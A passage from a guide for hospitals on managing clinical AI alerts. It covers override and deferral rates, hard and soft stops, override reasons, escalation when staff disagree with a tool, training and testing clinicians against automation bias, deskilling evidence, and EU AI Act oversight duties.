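Three reasons account for 650 of the 742 recorded overrides: repeating a measurement, reading the chart and talking to the patient. Doctors do these things before they reach a decision. If the hospital had counted these 650 cases as deferrals, it would have reported a deferral rate of 67% and an override rate of about 7%.

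The 7% is probably too low. Some doctors probably never followed up, which amounts to a rejection, and the counts do not show how many. Doctors could also place an order and select a reason at the same time, and Samal and colleagues then counted both.

The timing of the alert helps to explain the deferrals. Doctors saw it before the consultation began, and a doctor who has not yet spoken to the patient can hardly do anything sensible except defer. One wrote "Never met him yet." Another asked in capital letters for the removal of an alert that stopped them from starting a visit. Samal and colleagues chose that moment because it was the only one common to every doctor's routine at which they could still prescribe.

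Recorded acceptances were unreliable too. Doctors placed an order for the recommended blood test through the alert in 28.2% of firings but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of firings led to a signed order through the alert. Counting every click on "accept" as an acceptance would have given about three times the true figure. Doctors may well have ordered some of the tests and medicines elsewhere in the record. As described earlier, doctors in this trial who saw the alert did what it recommended more often than those who never saw it.

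A hospital can avoid much of this confusion by giving deferral its own button, which sets a time and creates a task for a named person. The kidney alert's reminder button set no time, created no task and required no reason, so it was the easiest response to choose. In 18 of the 182 cases, the doctor put the alert off again at a later visit. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that putting off an alert took clinicians as long as completing it, partly because the alert came back. It suggests a longer gap between appearances or a limit of two or three per visit. Either change would suit advice about smoking or blood pressure, but a deferred sepsis alert has to come back within minutes.

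### Soft stops and hard stops

Samal and colleagues call their alert a hard stop, but it was a soft stop, because a doctor could pass it by choosing a reason. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term for alerts that block an action or allow it only if a third party overrides the alert. Since people use the term both ways, a hospital buying software should ask the supplier who can get past a "hard stop", and how.

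A hard stop prevents the most harm when nearly every order it blocks is a mistake. A daily order of methotrexate for arthritis is a good candidate, because patients take the drug once a week, a daily dose can kill them, and an hour's delay while the doctor phones a pharmacist does no damage. A less accurate alert delays many more correct orders. If only 7 in 100 blocked orders are mistakes, as with the medication alerts described earlier, 93 patients wait for a phone call to protect 7. That may still be worthwhile if the 7 would have died, but not if some of the 93 needed the drug urgently. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment.

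Few AI outputs are accurate enough to justify a hard stop. The sepsis alert is right 30% of the time, so requiring doctors to get permission to reject it would produce 95 unnecessary calls for every 1,000 admissions. A soft stop takes a few seconds and at least puts the advice on the screen, though advice that can wait until the next day does not need to interrupt anyone. According to the same review, interrupting alerts are the only kind supported by randomised trials, but clinicians may still read good advice and not carry it out, as happened with the red alerts in Kenya.

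### Asking for a reason

Requiring clinicians to give a reason for every override makes the log complete, but the reasons may not be honest. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected a year of alerts from ten US health organisations. Clinicians had overridden 91% of the roughly 3.1 million alerts. Two organisations required a reason for every override. At the other eight, clinicians gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides.

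The lists of reasons ranged from 3 to 100 options. Seven of the ten organisations offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", usually because they used one list for every type of alert. Clinicians selected irrelevant reasons 84,911 times. Some were probably clicking whatever would clear the screen, in which case having to give a reason took up their time and produced no useful information.

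Free text has the same weakness. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined over four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff typed a reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter. The most common choice on the fixed list, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which records that a physician approved the override but not why.

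Yet the few genuine comments can be very informative. Among the 98 that doctors typed into the kidney alert were "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) and "Not PCP", meaning the alert had gone to someone other than the patient's regular doctor. A list written on the assumption that the alert was correct would have included neither. However, comments need some protection because they often contain patients' details and sometimes passwords, as Wright and colleagues knew from earlier work.

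Whether to require a reason for each override depends largely on how many overrides there are. One organisation in the US study required a reason for 1,335,764 overrides in a year. At five seconds each, that is about 1,850 hours, roughly a full-time job. Staff can expect to reject the sepsis alert 95 times per 1,000 admissions, and spending a minute recording each reason would add about an hour and a half to the 45 hours they already spend answering alerts.

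| Tool | Type of stop | Reason for overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Minor drug interactions | None, or a note beside the order | None |
| Serious drug interactions | Soft stop | One click from a short list written for that alert |
| Sepsis alert | Soft stop | One click and a sentence, or "emergency" with the reason added later |
| Daily methotrexate | Hard stop, with a pharmacist on call day and night | The doctor and the pharmacist each record one |

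For some reasons, the software should also start the next step. "Will monitor or take precautions" was the largest category in the US study, with 795,990 overrides, but only one organisation let clinicians order any of the monitoring from the alert itself, and only for a few drug pairs. Everywhere else, a busy doctor had to remember to order it separately. (One organisation supplied two thirds of all the reasons, so the ranking of categories may owe a lot to its list.)

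### Five reasons for departing from advice

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by where the disagreement came from. In their examples, the system recommends a particular medicine for patients with heart failure. The last column shows how a hospital could turn each category into a reason for a clinician to tick.

| Source of the disagreement | Example | Wording on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient admits to not taking existing medicines, which the record does not show | "I have information the system lacks" |
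| Clinical judgement | An experienced doctor looks at the same potassium result and decides against the medicine | "Same facts, different conclusion" |
| Workflow | The visit is too short to explain the medicine, so the doctor will do it next week | "No time, staff or equipment now" |
| Local protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the medicine | "Local rule or specialist plan applies" |
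| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started anyone on it and refers the patient instead | "I need help to carry this out" |

This proposal is untested and comes from a company that builds such systems, based on its work on a single platform. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may overlap in practice. They do not expect clinicians to label their own overrides reliably, so software would estimate the category from patterns, such as whether most experienced colleagues accept the same advice. A hospital without that software would depend on the categories its staff select.

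Few people will tick a box that says they lack skill. In the comments that Samal and colleagues quote from the kidney alert, no one admits to it. "I need help to carry this out" is easier to choose, and people will answer more honestly if choosing it brings help, such as a call from a pharmacist. The category is worth including because the remedy for a lack of skill is so different. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, 35 of 50 doctors reject a good recommendation because they are unsure how to carry it out. A system that learned from their rejections would stop making that recommendation.

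The workflow category needs more attention than Singh and colleagues give it. They would reasonably leave it out of the software's training data, but a hospital that ignored it would never learn that its visits are too short. Their example is also a deferral, since the doctor agrees with the advice and plans to act on it next week.

The scheme has no category for an output based on wrong data or for a patient who refuses. A practical list would add both, for a total of seven options, and make "defer until" a separate button.

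### When a doctor or a protocol sides with the system

The reason list is designed for someone who is free to act on a disagreement, but the person who disagrees often is not. Adam Hart, an experienced nurse, was helping in a Nevada emergency department when the system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for possible sepsis. According to Scientific American, the nurse in charge told Hart to start a fluid drip, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

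This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the patient. Even so, the arrangements were clearly weak, since she got a doctor's decision only because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

An AI output should not change who has authority over whom. A nurse in charge who could not order fluids on her own judgement still cannot order them after an AI alert, unless the hospital has approved a protocol that lets her. Any such protocol should list the patients for whom staff must stop and call a doctor. For fluids, that list would obviously include dialysis patients.

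When a nurse believes that following the output would harm the patient, she can take these steps:

1. State the fact that matters and the harm she expects: "She is on dialysis. This much fluid could flood her lungs."
2. Ask a doctor to come to the bedside now, and keep treating the patient in ways nobody disputes.
3. If the doctor sides with the system and she still thinks the treatment is dangerous, call the next most senior doctor. The hospital should set a limit for this, perhaps five minutes for a patient with low blood pressure.
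4. If she still cannot carry out the order safely, say so openly and hand the task over, so that the patient isn't left without care.
5. Write down the facts, who decided and when.

The same steps protect the patient if the nurse is wrong. With a good tool, many overrides are mistakes, and a doctor who examines the patient may find that the treatment is right. A disagreement over a long-term medicine can wait for the next ward round, but one over treatment already running through a drip needs a doctor straight away. The nurse should pause the treatment while the doctor is on the way if pausing is safer.

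Every tool also needs someone on each shift who can override it. Wells and Park open with a nurse who spends a week looking for anyone who can override the hospital's AI scheduling system. The nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences. To check whether its own staff would do better, a hospital can simply ask a night nurse whom she would call for an override.

Staff must also feel able to use the procedure. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 survey in which only 38% of 202 nurses felt safe overriding AI, and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. The survey was small and commercial, so the exact percentages matter little. But a nurse who expects an override to bring paperwork and an awkward meeting has a reason to follow the AI's advice, and a procedure without protection from retaliation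 will not remove that reason.

### Why a tool should not rank as a senior colleague

Lawton and colleagues advise hospitals not to treat AI as a senior colleague to whom clinicians are expected to defer. They expect most disagreements to involve advice that is defensible but not the best for the particular patient, which is harder to dismiss than an absurd output. In those cases, a clinician who thinks of the tool as senior is likely to doubt her own judgment, or to follow the advice because that looks safer.

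Clinicians may overestimate how well they would resist a tool's advice. Lawton and colleagues cite an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, in which 54% were confident that they would ignore AI recommendations they disagreed with. In the mock consultations, disagreeing with the tool unsettled clinicians much more than that figure suggests. One diabetes doctor said that without the tool, they would probably have phoned a colleague or looked up the national guidance next. A tool that feels like a colleague can therefore replace the second opinion a doctor would otherwise have sought.

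Rank and accuracy are separate, though. Lawton and colleagues want clinicians to feel confident in rejecting any output they believe is wrong or second best, but that belief may itself be wrong. The ear doctors described earlier were confident enough to reject a tool that was right 95% of the time, and lost about 30 correct diagnoses as a result. A laboratory test is a better comparison than a colleague of any grade. Doctors are not bound by a blood test, but a sensible doctor asks how often it is wrong in patients like hers before discarding the result.

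### Telling colleagues and the patient

A reason typed into an alert often fails to reach the person who needs it. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, note that pharmacists frequently find prescribers' reasons ambiguous. Wright and colleagues found reasons such as "defer to pharmacist", although the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. The doctor may then believe the pharmacist is checking the order, while the pharmacist assumes the doctor already has. Anyone who hands over a decision should speak to the person taking it on and get their agreement.

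There is more disagreement about whether to tell the patient. Lawton and colleagues would let clinicians decide, with guidance from the hospital, because doctors already use many calculators and scores without mentioning them. Some clinicians in the mock consultations thought that mentioning the AI would interrupt the conversation, while others found it helpful to show the patient its risk figures. People worried most about cases where the AI and the doctor disagreed. A member of the project's public panel said that hearing a machine contradict the doctor would make them "lose confidence all round".

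Clinicians who can choose whether to tell patients about the AI are, awkwardly, least likely to mention it when they have overridden it. One obstetrician deliberately did not tell a patient that the tool had suggested a vaginal birth, because the suggestion went against the obstetrician's own assessment. Some of the actors playing patients wanted to know about the AI because the decision was such a big event in a person's life. Lawton and colleagues partly accept this point, and want hospitals to list the critical decisions for which clinicians must always tell the patient about the AI.

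That list should include any case where the patient has seen the output or will find it in their online record, where the choice depends on what they value, where the override changes a plan they already know about, or where the output or the override may have harmed them. One or two sentences are usually enough: "The computer flagged a possible infection. I've examined you and I don't think you have one, but tell us straight away if you start to shiver or feel worse."

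Patients can also catch mistakes. Doctors later cancelled eight of the medicines ordered through the kidney alert and entered "error" as the reason. They appear to have ordered four of these by mistake, and they found out when the patients told them. One patient had noticed an unfamiliar blood pressure drug on a visit summary.

### Reporting a suspected fault

An override protects only the current patient, so if a fault in the tool prompted it, someone needs to report the fault to protect later patients. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives examples of faults that clinicians are well placed to spot. One alert, meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another, about suicide risk, relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list rather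 than on the reason for the current admission.

Clinicians can easily click past such alerts for years. Only two of the ten US organisations offered "error in data" as a reason, and clinicians chose it 2,841 times in more than two million. That count may be low more because the other eight organisations did not list the option than because data errors were rare.

Reporting should take one click from the override screen. The software can attach the time, the output, its input data and the tool's version, and the clinician adds a sentence about what looked wrong. Someone should reply, because staff who never hear back soon stop reporting. A third of the nurses in the August survey were already less willing to report a near miss.

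Some faults are too urgent to report on a form. If the sepsis alert has attached one patient's blood results to another patient's name, every score on the ward is suspect. The nurse should phone the person in charge of the tool and tell the ward to go back to scoring patients on paper instead of relying on it.

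## Training staff to use the tool and to disagree with it

A nurse can report that a sepsis score looks wrong only if she knows roughly what the tool should produce. A general course on AI would not tell her which observations her ward's alert uses or how often it is right.

Staff need training in three layers. General training explains that AI finds patterns in data from past patients, that its output can be wrong with no sign of uncertainty, and that people tend to go along with it. Tool training covers one product, including its threshold and the cases it gets wrong. Role training covers what each person has to do, which is different for the nurse who answers the alert and the manager who bought the tool. General training stays useful for years, but a software update can make tool training out of date.

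### What the guidance asks for

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, which works with health organisations, technology companies and patient groups. Under this guidance, a hospital should at a minimum define and document how users will get the tool's documentation and training for their role. General AI literacy for all staff is only something to consider. That order makes sense, because a nurse is safer knowing when a sepsis alert fails than knowing how machine learning works.

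The guidance also tells hospitals to identify which tools staff must train on before launch and which need regular training. It does not specify a syllabus, training hours or a pass mark. The two organisations announced plans for practical playbooks, followed by a voluntary certification programme based on them. A hospital seeking certification should therefore check the current requirements instead of relying on the 2025 text.

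Health Education England, then the body responsible for training NHS staff, sorted people into five groups by what they do with AI. Shapers set national policy, Drivers handle leadership and purchasing for a region or hospital, and Creators build the tools. Embedders install and check the tools and train the Users, who work with them. Every User needs training on the product, but someone who uses AI to book appointments needs much less additional training than a doctor who uses it to make high-stakes decisions. Clinicians should be proficient at handling disagreements between the AI and their own intuition.

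The scheme has no separate type for the senior colleague whom a nurse calls when she disagrees with the tool. It also leaves cognitive biases out of the advanced training for Drivers. That is a mistake, because a manager who does not know why people follow wrong advice may set a target for fewer overrides and lead staff to follow wrong advice more often. Health Education England last reviewed the scheme in April 2023, so hospitals will have to add material on language models.

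Lawton and colleagues want the companies that develop AI tools to train clinicians in what the tool is for, where the developer tested it, what its training data leave out and where its thresholds lie. They want hospitals to make sure that staff receive this training and have protected time for it. One obstetrician in the mock consultations had no reason to doubt the tool's figures because they were all familiar. Checking figures against what one already knows is reasonable, but it doesn't work for unfamiliar figures, which are the ones a clinician most needs help with.

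The developer knows the product best, but it wants staff to use it and may know little about the hospital's patients. Its trainer can explain how the threshold works, but someone from the hospital should teach staff when to override the tool, using cases from the hospital's own records.

NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, also expects developers to train staff. In its advice on collecting evidence about one AI product, it recommends finishing training and set-up before data collection begins, to allow for learning effects. A hospital that counts overrides from the first day will mix the tool's errors with beginners' mistakes. The hospital still has to watch for harm from the first patient onward, but can leave the early weeks out of later comparisons.

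### A syllabus for four roles

This syllabus uses the invented sepsis alert. In the NHS scheme, the bedside user and the senior reviewer are both Users, the local lead is an Embedder, and the manager is a Driver.

| | Bedside user | Senior reviewer | Local lead | Manager or buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Which patients the alert covers, and that a child should never have a score | Which patients fit the rules but suit the tool badly, such as those on steroids | How local patients differ from those in the developer's tests | Whether the hospital's purpose matches the developer's |
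| Threshold | About 30% of alerts are right, and 10 of every 50 patients with sepsis get none | How those figures change from ward to ward | How to recalculate them for a new threshold or new patients | How many staff hours each threshold costs |
| Known failures | What can set it off wrongly, and what it cannot detect | Which failures have already reached patients | How to test for failures with local cases | What the contract obliges the developer to disclose, and how soon |
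| Override steps | Practising all eight, including deferral and the call to a senior | Examining the patient before hearing the tool's finding, then settling the disagreement | Making sure every shift has someone who can override | Why a low override rate is a poor target, and how to protect staff who speak up |
| Fault reporting | The one-click report, and when to phone instead | Noticing the same complaint from several colleagues | Investigating, replying, and warning other wards | When to switch the tool off, and who then does its work |

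In a small hospital, one person may be both local lead and senior reviewer. Health Education England allows a team to meet its requirements collectively. That works for skills such as testing the software, but every bedside user has to know the override steps, because a colleague who knows them may be off duty at night.

Health Education England's interviewees named Embedders, the local leads who write the training and keep it up to date, among the least common types of worker in the workforce. A hospital should therefore count the lead's time as part of the tool's cost.

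Users of tools built on language models also need to learn that one wrong detail in a patient's notes can make the answer wrong. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who put a single false detail, such as a laboratory value, into each of 300 invented cases. Six language models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers on average. Instructions designed to prevent this reduced the figure to 44%. Teaching staff to write better prompts helps, but they also have to check the facts given to the model.

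### Trained doctors still follow wrong advice

The most relevant trials come from Pakistan. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out a plan to measure how far doctors accept errors from ChatGPT. They report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

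Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Unaltered advice (22 doctors) | Errors in three of six cases (22 doctors) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
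|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

The planted errors affected only half the cases. If both groups did equally well on the rest, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points where the advice was wrong.

Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor received it, and untrained doctors might have done much worse. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so part of the gap between the groups may come from losing three useful answers rather than from being misled. Only a third group, working without AI, could separate the two effects.

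An earlier trial by the same team has a similar limitation. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports that doctors who used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with conventional resources scored 43%. Both groups had the training, so the trial measured the value of access to AI, although *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* presents it as a test of whether training helps.

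*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 American trial that recruited 50 doctors by specialty and not by AI training. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The trained Pakistani doctors gained 28 points, but the difference between the two trials is not strong evidence for training, because the Pakistani doctors scored only 43% without AI and so had far more room to improve. The American result does suggest that trainers could also work on helping doctors get more out of the model. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, while the doctors who had it scored only 2 points higher.

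*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average of scores from three other language models. The group that saw this information had reasoning scores 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

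That is a worthwhile gain for doctors who had already been trained, and it suggests that hospitals should not rely on courses alone. However, some doctors may simply have obeyed the traffic light. If so, they were trusting three models instead of one, and would do badly whenever all the models made the same error.

A hospital could test whether its own training works by having the local lead choose at random the order in which wards are trained, since most hospitals have to train wards in batches anyway. Once the first batch has finished, trained and untrained staff would all review the same cases, with errors planted in the tool's advice. If the trained staff do no better than those still waiting, the course needs to change.

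### A test with planted errors

Attending a course does not show that someone can disagree with the tool, or agree with it when it is right. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that testing staff before a tool goes live is not standard practice. Medical schools have begun to try something similar. In a pilot described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used an application with a built-in chatbot.

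For the sepsis alert, a nurse or doctor could work through 20 cases while an assessor watches. The test should mix four kinds of material:

- Correct outputs that anyone would expect, such as an alert for a patient who is plainly very ill.
- Correct outputs that look wrong. The tool flags a man who is sitting up and eating lunch, and who turns out to have a blood infection.
- Planted false alerts, such as one that salbutamol and steroids explain.
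- Planted misses. The screen stays silent for a confused woman with low blood pressure, because her heart tablets keep her pulse slow.

Correct but surprising outputs matter as much as the errors. A test made up of errors alone would reward a doctor who rejects everything.

Writing the cases takes work, but language models can draft them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainee radiologists on synthetic cases that reviewers had agreed on. Trainees further along in their radiology training were much less prone to automation bias, although the size of that effect is uncertain with so few people. In a hospital, two senior clinicians should separately decide the right action for each case and discard any case on which they disagree.

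The order of the cases matters too, because a run of right answers builds trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital's test should also open with several correct outputs, and the staff taking it should not know how many errors to expect.

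The assessor scores wrong acceptances and wrong overrides separately. Here are the results of two invented doctors.

| Type of case | Cases | Dr Adams's mistakes | Dr Baker's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert, patient looks ill | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct alert, patient looks well | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct silence, patient looks well | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct silence, patient has a fever from another cause | 3 | 0 | 1 |
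| False alert | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Missed sepsis | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Wrong acceptances** | **8** | **5 (63%)** | **1 (13%)** |
| **Wrong overrides** | **12** | **0 (0%)** | **4 (33%)** |
| **Right decisions** | **20** | **15 (75%)** | **15 (75%)** |

The two doctors have the same total score but opposite faults. Dr Adams follows the tool too readily, especially when it gives no alert, and should practise examining patients before looking at the screen. Dr Baker relies too much on how patients look, and needs to see real patients who looked well when the alert first detected their sepsis. Sending both on the same course again would waste much of their time. If the hospital allows at most one wrong acceptance and two wrong overrides, each doctor fails one of the two limits, whereas both would have passed with an overall pass mark of 70%.

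The assessor also needs to know how each doctor reached the decision, since a lucky guess would otherwise score the same as good reasoning. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the public registration of the Pakistani trial, describes a marking scheme designed to detect uncritical acceptance of errors. A hospital could do something similar by asking doctors for the evidence against the tool's output in every case and noting whether they checked the input data, recorded their reason and reported the suspected fault. Deferring a decision counts as correct if it was safe to wait and the doctor set a time to return to it.

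Eight planted errors can reveal a serious problem but are too few to rank staff. A doctor who accepts one of the eight could have a true rate of accepting errors anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. The mix of cases is also artificial. On the medical wards, 70% of alerts are false but only about 1% of patients without an alert have sepsis, whereas both figures are 40% in this test. The assessor should explain this afterwards so that nobody returns to the ward expecting four in ten patients without an alert to have sepsis. Staff who know they are being tested also look harder for errors, so their scores reflect their best performance.

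### When to retrain after an update

How much retraining staff need depends on what the update changes.

| Change | Training |
|---|---|
| New layout or colours | A message with a picture, before the change |
| New threshold | A short briefing with the new figures, and a few practice cases |
| New ward or type of patient | Tool and role training for the new users, with cases from those patients |
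| New kind of output, such as a scribe that starts to suggest tests | Full training and a new test before anyone uses it |
| New model behind the same screen | Retraining on every test case that now gives a different output |

Even a change of threshold can mislead people who learned the old figures. If the hospital lowers the sepsis threshold as in the earlier example, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 30% to 19%. A nurse who does not know about the change may conclude that the tool has broken, or start to doubt her own judgement because she is rejecting so many alerts.

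A change to the model is harder to deal with than a change to the screen, because users can't see it. The local lead can run the old test cases through the new version and compare the outputs. If 3 of 20 outputs have changed, the lead can use those three cases to teach staff. If none has changed, that is mildly reassuring, but the new version may still fail on a kind of patient missing from the test cases.

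A hospital can recheck a tool and brief its staff after an update only if the supplier announces the update. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to set up clear channels with suppliers so that they learn of changes that might require rechecking the tool. The purchase contract is the obvious place to require these announcements, with enough notice to brief all staff, including the night staff.

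### Keeping the skills that overriding depends on

Staff cannot catch a tool's mistakes if they can no longer do the task without it. Much of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on several Polish centres that had introduced such software. Before its introduction, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In 1,000 examinations, that would mean finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients.

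The study compared two periods and had no group of endoscopists who continued without AI, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating.

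This finding raises a problem for randomised trials, which measure the benefit of AI against doctors working without it. If those doctors have already lost some skill through using AI on other days, the trials will overstate the benefit.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

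| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, none of that gain remained once the AI was removed, so using it had not improved the doctors' own skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before it was introduced. A fall as large as the Polish one, about 27% lower odds, is just outside that range.

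The Norwegian trial does not settle the matter, because it ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, where any loss of skill might show up first. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. For most hospitals the Polish situation is the relevant one, because staff who use a tool every day have to manage without it when it fails.

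A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in unaided examinations after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the study as robust evidence, and reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved further while weaker ones stayed the same. But the study took place at a single centre, some of the researchers had developed the software, and three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. The editorial also describes the fall in Poland as worst among less experienced endoscopists, whereas Pedersen and colleagues describe the Polish doctors as experienced.

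One plausible cause of the loss is that endoscopists search less actively with AI. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, as though they were waiting for the software to mark something. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) are less worried. They argue that a doctor who leaves part of the searching to AI can pay more attention to other things, such as exposing every fold of the bowel. They consider that shift harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

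Hospital leaders disagree about which skills staff need to preserve. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health observes that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade of MetroHealth, a surgeon, recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but he says that years later the technology could deal with many of those complications without open surgery. His experience is a fair warning against keeping old skills out of habit, but it applies less well to a sepsis alert, which cannot identify the patients it has missed. A sensible rule is to preserve any skill that staff need to work when the tool is down or to recognise its errors.

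*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were putting safeguards in place to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

An audit of unaided work needs many examinations. An endoscopist who normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients could, by chance alone, find them in anywhere from 19% to 37% of 100 examinations, so a fall of six percentage points would not stand out. To detect such a fall reliably, a unit would have to pool about 800 unaided examinations from each period it compares.

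Doctors who practise without AI on real patients may also miss polyps that it would have helped them find. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 when the AI was on. They could practise more safely on recorded videos, or with a supervisor who watches the AI's marks on a second screen and speaks up before the examination ends. Similarly, for one shift every few months, ward staff could score patients for sepsis on paper while the alerts go only to a senior nurse, who steps in if the staff miss someone. This also tests the ward's plan for when the tool stops working.

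Trainees have a different problem, since they may never acquire the skill. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, argues that they learn by working through harder and harder cases under supervision, and that a tool that keeps supplying the answer takes that practice away. A hospital can require a set number of unaided cases before a trainee gets access to the tool, and can hide the output in some later cases. A trainee who passes the 20-case test with the tool should also sit a version without it, because a doctor who has never learned to recognise sepsis unaided has no independent judgement to compare with the tool's answer.

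## The legal right to override and who answers for the result

A nurse who can spot a wrong alert may still follow it if she expects her manager to punish her for ignoring it, and a doctor may do the same if she thinks a court will hold the ignored alert against her. Legislators have dealt with different parts of this problem. The European Union's rules mostly concern how suppliers design the software and whom hospitals put in charge of it. US device law considers whether a clinician can check the advice, and the American bills on overriding concern punishment by employers. Courts still largely decide who pays when a patient is harmed.

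### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. The human oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to deliver such a system in a form that lets its overseers do five things. The right-hand column applies them to the invented sepsis alert.

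| What the overseer must be able to do | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong | The nurse in charge knows that the alert misses 10 of every 50 patients with sepsis, and can see when it last scored each patient |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The supplier's training material warns about it, with examples |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which measurements set off the alert |
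| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The doctor can reject the alert and cancel any order it started |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The nurse in charge can switch the alert off, and the ward scores patients on paper |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier has some room to argue about how much a given tool needs. The supplier can also meet part of the rule by specifying measures for the hospital to put in place. A stop procedure may therefore exist only in the manual until the hospital decides who can use it at night.

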